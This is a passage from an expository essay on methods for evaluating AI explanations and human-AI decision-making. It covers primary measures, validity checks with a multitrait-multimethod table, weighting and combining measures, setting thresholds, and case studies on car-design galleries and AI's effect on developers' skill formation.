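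One of their examples is a study in which people see flight details and an AI's prediction of whether the flight will be late, then decide whether to book. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses a dollar if it is late. Not booking loses 50 cents if the flight would have been on time and earns 80 cents if it would have been late. Suppose the evidence implies a 40% chance of delay. The expected scores are

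$$\text{book: } 0.6 \times 0.50 - 0.4 \times 1.00 = -0.10 \qquad \text{don't book: } -0.6 \times 0.50 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = +0.02$$

so the best decision is not to book. If the flight then leaves on time, a researcher who counts right and wrong outcomes would record an error, although the participant made the best choice available. And if both kinds of mistake cost the same, booking would be the better choice at 40%. A participant who doesn't know the scores has to guess which problem to solve, and the researcher can't tell a bad decision from a different guess.

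Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of those gave participants enough information in at least one condition to support such conclusions. The other 29 can still show that one group followed the AI more often than another, but not that it followed the AI too often.

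The demand for a well-defined decision can be compatible with small, practical studies, because it concerns what participants know, not how many conditions or people a study has. A study with one comparison, a dozen practitioners and a clear scoring rule could satisfy both sides. Real work can make the requirement easier to meet, because a fraud analyst already knows roughly how common fraud is and what a missed case costs. Hoffman and colleagues call significance testing necessary but want experts to judge whether an improvement matters in practice.

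Keeping a task realistic conflicts with measuring people against an ideal when nobody has written down how serious different mistakes are or can establish the right answer, as in much military and medical work. An evaluator could invent a scoring rule, but that would make the task less realistic. It is probably better to keep the task realistic and make a weaker claim, reporting how the results changed but not how far people fell short of the ideal.

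### Protecting the comparison

Even a well-chosen claim can't be tested properly if the groups differ in something besides the explanations. In 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance. Most worked on language models in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and software, and they had met several problems of this kind. Some, such as models that change during a study or the selective participation that METR faced, apply to any long study of AI. Others take a particular form in studies of explanations.

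People in the comparison group may get help the evaluator didn't intend. One researcher expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group can't easily obtain the drug. In a study of explanations, a participant who sees only a prediction could paste the case into a chatbot and ask for the reasons. If 20% of the comparison group did this and explanations added ten points to a person's score, the measured benefit would be eight points. The researchers suggest monitoring participants' use of AI, lending them restricted laptops, or offering an "amnesty" afterwards so that people can admit to breaking the rules and still be paid.

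Participants also know whether they have the AI's help, and their expectations may change how they work. To account for this, an evaluator can give the comparison group fake explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues used fakes that listed random or irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a purchase's timestamp. Analysts lost about as much revenue with the fake explanations (9.0%) as with the real ones (9.7%), which suggests that the content of the real ones contributed little. The fakes were an imperfect placebo because the analysts noticed that something was wrong and rated the information as much poorer.

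Finally, a realistic study covers only some of the ways people could use a system, so finding no benefit in one use doesn't rule out a benefit in others. For example, a null result on routine fraud checks is weak evidence about whether the same explanations would help an engineer find a fault in the model.

### Choosing primary measures in advance

Kelly and colleagues, like the medical guidelines mentioned earlier, recommend naming a single primary measure of success before collecting data. They don't say how to choose the right one for explanations, but the problems above suggest some rules. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether explanations help sonographers reject an AI's bad estimates.

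The evaluator should start from the claim and ask which result would show it to be false. Sonographers' average error on images where the AI is wrong by more than two weeks is a better primary measure than their average error on all images, which could improve even if they rejected no more bad estimates than before. A trust rating would not test the claim, because trust could rise or fall whether or not the claim was true.

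The measure also needs to leave room for improvement. If an AI is right on 95% of cases, someone who always follows it scores 95%, and even perfect explanations could add only five points to overall accuracy. Explanations that helped people catch a fifth of the errors would add one point, which a small study would almost certainly miss. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating an ideal participant before recruiting people. It also helps to simulate one participant who always follows the AI and one who always ignores it. If all three get similar scores, the evaluator needs different cases or a different measure.

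From the start, the measure should weight each type of error by how serious it is, as in the fraud experiment. The evaluator should agree on these weights with the people who do the job and tell participants what they are. Changing the weights after seeing the results would let the evaluator choose ones that make the results look good.

The hospital may also insist that sonographers don't start rejecting good estimates. If both conditions must hold, the evaluator can test each at the 5% level, because the chance of wrongly declaring success is still no more than 5%. But the study is then more likely to miss a real success. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. Raising that to 80% requires about a 90% chance on each test. If success on either measure would be enough, the evaluator should instead split the 5%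 between them.

Next, the evaluator has to decide the smallest improvement that would matter and check whether there are enough people and cases to detect it. If the hospital cares about an improvement of three days but has only 12 sonographers, whose results vary by six days, the study could reliably detect only improvements of about 5.3 days or more. The hospital can add images, recruit from other hospitals or describe the study as a search for large effects. It shouldn't run the study as planned and report that explanations made no difference.

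All other measures are secondary, and each should have a stated purpose. If the study finds no effect, a log of which explanations sonographers opened would show whether the explanations were useless or nobody read them. A short prediction test would show whether sonographers knew when the AI tends to fail. If researchers can't say what they would conclude from a high or low score on a measure, participants' time is better spent on more images.

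## Combining the measures into one judgement

At the end of a study like the hospital's, an evaluator has an error rate, a log of what the sonographers did, a short prediction test and perhaps a few questionnaires. The hospital wants to know whether to use the explanations. Combining the results makes sense only if each measure actually measures what it is named for. A trust questionnaire, for instance, might mostly record how generously people rate.

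### Checking that measures capture what they name

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out a way to check this. The evaluator measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts the correlations between all the measures in one table. In the invented example below, 200 users answer questionnaires about their trust in an AI and their understanding of it. The evaluator also measures trust through behaviour, by recording how often users follow the AI's advice without checking, and understanding through a test of how well they predict its answers.

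| | Trust questionnaire | Understanding questionnaire | Trusting behaviour | Prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Understanding questionnaire | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Trusting behaviour | 0.30 | 0.12 | (0.75) | |
| Prediction test | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.14 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a measure agrees with itself, for example when the same people take it twice.

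Two sound measures of trust should correlate strongly with each other, and more strongly than either does with a measure of something else. Here the two measures of trust correlate at only 0.30, while the two questionnaires, which are supposed to measure different things, correlate at 0.70. This suggests a shared-method effect, in which people who give high ratings on one questionnaire tend to give them on the other, whatever the questions are.

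A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in each questionnaire's scores comes from the trait it is meant to measure, 60% from a general habit of rating high or low, and the rest from chance. If real trust and real understanding correlate at 0.4, the questionnaires will correlate at

$$0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.60 = 0.70$$

and six-sevenths of that comes from the rating habit.

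Other explanations are possible. People who understand the AI may really trust it more. Following advice may be a poor measure of trust, since it also depends on the stakes and on how busy people are. If the AI is nearly always right, almost everyone will follow it, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures. Noise in the measures also lowers correlations, though correcting for the reliabilities in the table raises 0.30 only to 0.30 / √(0.85 × 0.75), or about 0.38. In a study of 40 users instead of 200, a correlation of 0.30 would be consistent with a true correlation from about 0 to 0.56.

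The prediction test helps to separate these explanations. If the questionnaires share no rating habit, the true correlation between trust and understanding must be about 0.70 / 0.85, or 0.82. The trust questionnaire's correlation with the prediction test should then be 0.25, about 82% of the understanding questionnaire's. The correlation in the table is 0.12, which favours the shared-method explanation, but 200 users are too few to settle the matter.

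In the Collaborative Gym sessions that Imai and colleagues analysed, users' ratings of the outcome correlated at 0.62 with their ratings of the communication, but at only 0.14 with a language model's scores for the quality of the same outcome. This could be because some users tend to rate everything high and others tend to rate everything low. Users and the language model may also judge the outcome by different standards, because a user knows whether a travel plan suits them and the language model can only check it against a list.

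Statisticians have built more elaborate models to separate traits from methods. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh and colleagues (2026) argue that these models often fail to produce a solution and that researchers disagree about how to specify them. An evaluator with a few dozen users can probably read the table instead, and count two questionnaires as one if they look like one measure. Counting them separately would give users' rating habits double weight in the final judgement.

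### Three ways to combine results

A profile keeps the measures separate and sets a minimum for each. The hospital might require that sonographers catch 80% of the AI's bad estimates and that their average error stay below ten days. This assumes that nothing can make up for missing a minimum, so faster work can't compensate for missed errors. A profile can't rank two systems that both pass, and it doesn't distinguish a system that narrowly misses a minimum from one that misses it by a lot. Each added minimum also makes a good system more likely to fail by chance, as does requiring success on two primary measures, so evaluators should set minimums only for what is essential.

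Ranking by a composite score means assuming that a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another at a fixed rate. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on assisted maths practice by 48% and lowered scores on a later unassisted exam by 17%. Averaging the two gives a gain of 15.5%, even though the students had learned less. If the measures had been kept separate in a profile, with a minimum for the exam, the tutor would have failed.

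A causal model connects the measures instead of adding them up. In the DARPA model, explanations change understanding, and understanding changes performance. If this is right and performance is poor, the evaluator can see which step failed and fix it. However, the evaluator can't use the model to judge whether performance is good enough, and it is hard to establish that understanding changes performance.

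Suppose a study assigns explanations at random. Let $E$ be 1 for users who get them and 0 for the rest, and let $X$ be a user's experience. Explanations raise understanding $U$ by two points. They also raise performance $P$ by six points, but only because reading them makes people slow down. Experience raises both, and understanding has no effect on performance at all:

$$U = 2E + X \qquad P = 6E + 3X$$

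Since $X = U - 2E$, it follows that

$$P = 6E + 3(U - 2E) = 3U$$

An evaluator who measures $E$, $U$ and $P$ but not experience will find that performance rises by three points for every point of understanding, and that explanations predict no further improvement once the analysis accounts for understanding. These data fit the causal chain perfectly, but a course on how the AI works would improve the sonographers' understanding without improving their performance.

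Random assignment shows that explanations changed both understanding and performance, but not that the change in understanding caused the change in performance. To test that, the evaluator has to change understanding separately, for example by teaching a random half of the users about the AI without explaining individual cases. This test is imperfect, because the lesson might also change how much they trust the AI.

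### Where the weights come from

A composite needs weights, and one of the oldest ways to find them comes from research on telephone services that people talk to. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed the formula

$$\text{performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ is success at the task, each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of turns in the conversation, and $\alpha$ and $w_i$ are weights. $\mathcal{N}$ standardises each measure, which means expressing it as the number of standard deviations above or below average, so that turns and seconds can go into the same sum. Success is corrected for chance:

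$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of details, such as the departure city, that the system got right and $P(E)$ is the share it would get right by luck. A system that gets 79.5% right when luck would give 7.9% has a $\kappa$ of 0.78.

To find the weights, the evaluator asks users how satisfied they are and calculates which weights best predict their answers. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on two train timetable services. Service A is more successful, with an average $\kappa$ of 0.83 against service B's 0.66, but correcting misunderstandings takes 27 utterances, against ten with service B. The weights are 0.40 for success and 0.78 for corrections. Service A gains about 0.10 for its success and loses about 0.54 for its corrections, so it scores −0.44, while service B scores +0.44.

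The less successful service scores higher overall because satisfaction in this example depends more on avoiding corrections than on success. Weighting the measures by satisfaction may be fair for train times, but it would be a bad method for medical advice. Patients often can't tell whether the advice was right, so their satisfaction would be a poor guide to how much correctness should count.

Weights may also fail to transfer to other systems, tasks or users. Walker and colleagues warn against applying them to a new system or task without checking. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports a later test in which weights fitted to novices could not predict experienced users' ratings of a voice-dialling service.

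Imai and colleagues adapted the idea to work with language models but dropped the regression. Their index is standardised quality minus standardised cost, calculated separately for each task:

$$P_z = z(Q) - z(C)$$

This gives the two equal weight, and the choice can decide the result. Take two systems, X and Y.

| System | Quality | Cost | Quality minus cost | Twice quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
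| X | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Y | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With equal weights, Y leads X 0.6 to 0.2. If quality counts twice as much as cost, X leads 1.2 to 0.9. The ranking changes when quality counts about 1.57 times as much as cost (1.1 / 0.7). This ratio is worth reporting because a hospital that is sure quality matters at least twice as much as cost can choose X without agreeing on an exact weight. If one system is better on both measures, the hospital doesn't need to discuss weights.

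Imai and colleagues say that their main findings hold under different relative weights of quality and cost. However, the checks they report vary only how they count cost, so those checks don't rule out reversals like the one above.

Standardising the measures also sets an implicit trade-off between them. If quality scores vary by 0.2 points between sessions and token use varies by 10,000 tokens, equal weights make 0.2 points of quality worth 10,000 tokens, which nobody may have intended.

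### Setting thresholds

Standardised scores always average zero, so the best of five bad systems still gets a good score. To decide whether any of them is good enough, the evaluator needs a threshold on the original scale. The definition of a measure doesn't supply one because, as *Measures for explainable AI* points out, it covers how to take the measurement but not how to interpret it.

Suppose a hospital dates 10,000 pregnancies a year with an AI that is wrong by more than two weeks on 2% of them, or 200. If sonographers catch 80% of these errors, 40 wrong dates get through. A study can estimate both rates, but the people responsible for the patients have to decide whether 40 is acceptable, because that depends on how the hospital will use the dates.

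Once they have agreed on a tolerable number of missed errors, $T$, the rest is arithmetic. With $N$ cases and an AI that is badly wrong on a share $e$ of them,

$$\text{minimum catch rate} = 1 - \frac{T}{Ne}$$

The hospital needs a catch rate of 80% if it tolerates 40 missed errors, and 95% if it tolerates ten. If an update halves the AI's error rate, a catch rate of 60% is enough to keep missed errors to 40. So the hospital may need a new threshold whenever the AI changes, even if its policy stays the same.

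The stakes also determine how sure the hospital needs to be. If sonographers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could be from about 79% to 96%. For a low-stakes use, an estimate above 80% may be enough. For a high-stakes use, the hospital might also require the bottom of the range to be above 80%, which would take more test cases.

A threshold for understanding is much harder to set, because nobody knows how many wrong dates to expect when users score 60% on a prediction test. The evaluator could look for a score below which users start missing more errors. If there isn't one, the test is better used for diagnosis than as a condition for approval.

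### Acting on disagreement

When two measures conflict, the evaluator should first check for mundane explanations, such as different users, different cases, or a measure based on only a handful of decisions. If no such explanation accounts for the conflict, it usually determines which test to run next.

Suppose sonographers get good results with the AI but can't predict when it will fail. They may be following a good AI, or they may have a skill they can't put into words, like some of the people who ran the simulated sugar factory. The evaluator can find out by giving them cases the AI gets wrong. If they catch the errors, the prediction test probably asked the wrong questions, and the evaluator can accept the good results. If they don't, the results depend on the AI staying accurate. The hospital could still use the AI for the kinds of scan already tested, monitor its accuracy and send unusual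 scans to a specialist, but it shouldn't count the sonographers as a safeguard against the AI's errors.

High satisfaction combined with poor recovery from errors is more dangerous, because users can't complain about errors they don't notice. The students who saw a language model's explanations of LSAT questions rated the explanations highly but missed more than half of the model's errors. If errors matter, poor recovery should decide the overall judgement, whatever the satisfaction score. The designers could keep what users like but have the explanation draw attention to something else, such as evidence against the AI's answer. They would then need to test recovery again on new errors, since users may have learned to spot the old ones.

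The opposite conflict, good recovery and low satisfaction, is a reason to find out what annoys people before they stop using the system.

Results can also differ between the laboratory and the workplace, as they did for the eye-disease AI in Thailand. Whether to use the AI in the workplace should depend on the workplace result. Evaluators sometimes lack that result because, according to researchers cited by the National Academies, nothing required developers to test AI systems in real settings, and few did.

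### The Genetic Car Designer

One attempt to combine methods used the Genetic Car Designer, a web toy in which an algorithm evolves simple two-dimensional cars to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. Users can edit cars or pick designs for the next generation from galleries. Three galleries came from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts designs by a feature such as wheel size and keeps the best one in each range. A fourth gallery showed a random selection of earlier designs.

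*Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (Walton, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reports data from 808 sessions by members of the public and a laboratory study with 12 engineering students. The same person may account for several of the 808 sessions. People only watched the algorithm work in half of these sessions and used the galleries in 14%.

Among sessions in which people did something, the initial design improved by 373% on average when they looked at a gallery and by 197% when they didn't. But the sessions with galleries also lasted longer, 22.5 minutes on average against 9.4, and designs tended to improve more in longer sessions even when nobody intervened. Perhaps the galleries kept people interested, or perhaps people who were already interested stayed longer and looked at more. The field data can't separate these explanations, because users chose whether to look.

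Researchers usually judge such tools by how often users select the algorithm's suggestions. In the laboratory study, three of the 12 students selected none, so by that measure the galleries had no influence on them. But students who selected nothing still reported using the galleries for inspiration, and one described copying from the variations in them.

Some students' opinions also conflicted with their behaviour. Five students thought the random gallery was better overall, four preferred the MAP-Elites gallery and three had mixed views. But three of the five who preferred the random gallery had selected more designs from the MAP-Elites one. Walton and colleagues suggest that some students were exploring, and found bad designs useful for learning what makes a car fail. If so, neither measure was wrong, and combining them into one score would have hidden the conflict.

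The interviews therefore gave a good reason to measure viewing as well as selecting, but they couldn't correct the comparison between people who chose to look and people who didn't. The 2024 version concludes that neither study gave convincing evidence that MAP-Elites suggestions helped more than random ones. The abstract of the journal version, *From Metrics to Meaning* (2026), leaves this out and describes the MAP-Elites galleries as "leading to higher-quality design outcomes". The earlier conclusion fits the evidence better. To support the later one, the researchers would need to randomly assign each session to have no gallery, a random gallery or a MAP-Elites gallery.

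### AI use and skill formation

The main strength of the experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) was random assignment. The researchers had 52 mostly junior software developers learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library, by writing two short features with it. A randomly chosen group had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

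The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance, but scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, although Anthropic's summary of the study gives it as 17%. An evaluator with only the completion times would have judged the tool harmless and perhaps slightly useful.

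To find out why scores differed, Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted people by how they used the AI.

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
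| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The experiment shows that access to this AI lowered scores on this quiz, but it doesn't establish that this happened because people thought less and so learned less, though the table could be read that way. Participants chose how to use the AI, and better programmers may have asked better questions, just as experience raised both understanding and performance in the equations above. The groups are also tiny, and the researchers called a pattern high-scoring if its average was at least 65%, so the gap between high- and low-scoring patterns is partly a result of how they were sorted.

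Anthropic's summary states that the patterns don't establish causes. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* makes the same point about randomised trials of AI and learning in general, because researchers randomised the interface or the feedback, not how people thought. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reasonably cites the experiment as causal evidence that using AI while learning lowers later unaided performance. But it wrongly adds that people who delegated to the AI scored lowest, when those who used it for debugging had the lowest average.

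Whether the result counts against the AI depends on what a firm needs from its developers. The lower quiz scores don't matter to a firm that needs one script and will never use Trio again, but they should worry one that expects its developers to check AI-written code, especially as the largest gap was on debugging questions. As Imai and colleagues note, if the goal is learning, the quality term in their index has to measure learning. With quiz scores as the quality term and time as the other term, the AI group was behind by about 0.74 standard deviations on the quiz and ahead by roughly 0.24 on time. With equal weights, it trails by 0.5 overall, and it would lead only if time mattered about three times as much as learning.

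The quiz came minutes after the task, so the lasting effect is unknown. The group without AI also ran into more errors, which probably gave them more practice at debugging. A follow-up could randomly assign developers to an AI that writes code, an AI that answers only conceptual questions, or no AI, and test them again some months later. If the developers limited to conceptual questions did as well as those without AI, that would suggest that asking such questions lets people use AI without learning less, and isn't just a habit of people who learn well anyway.
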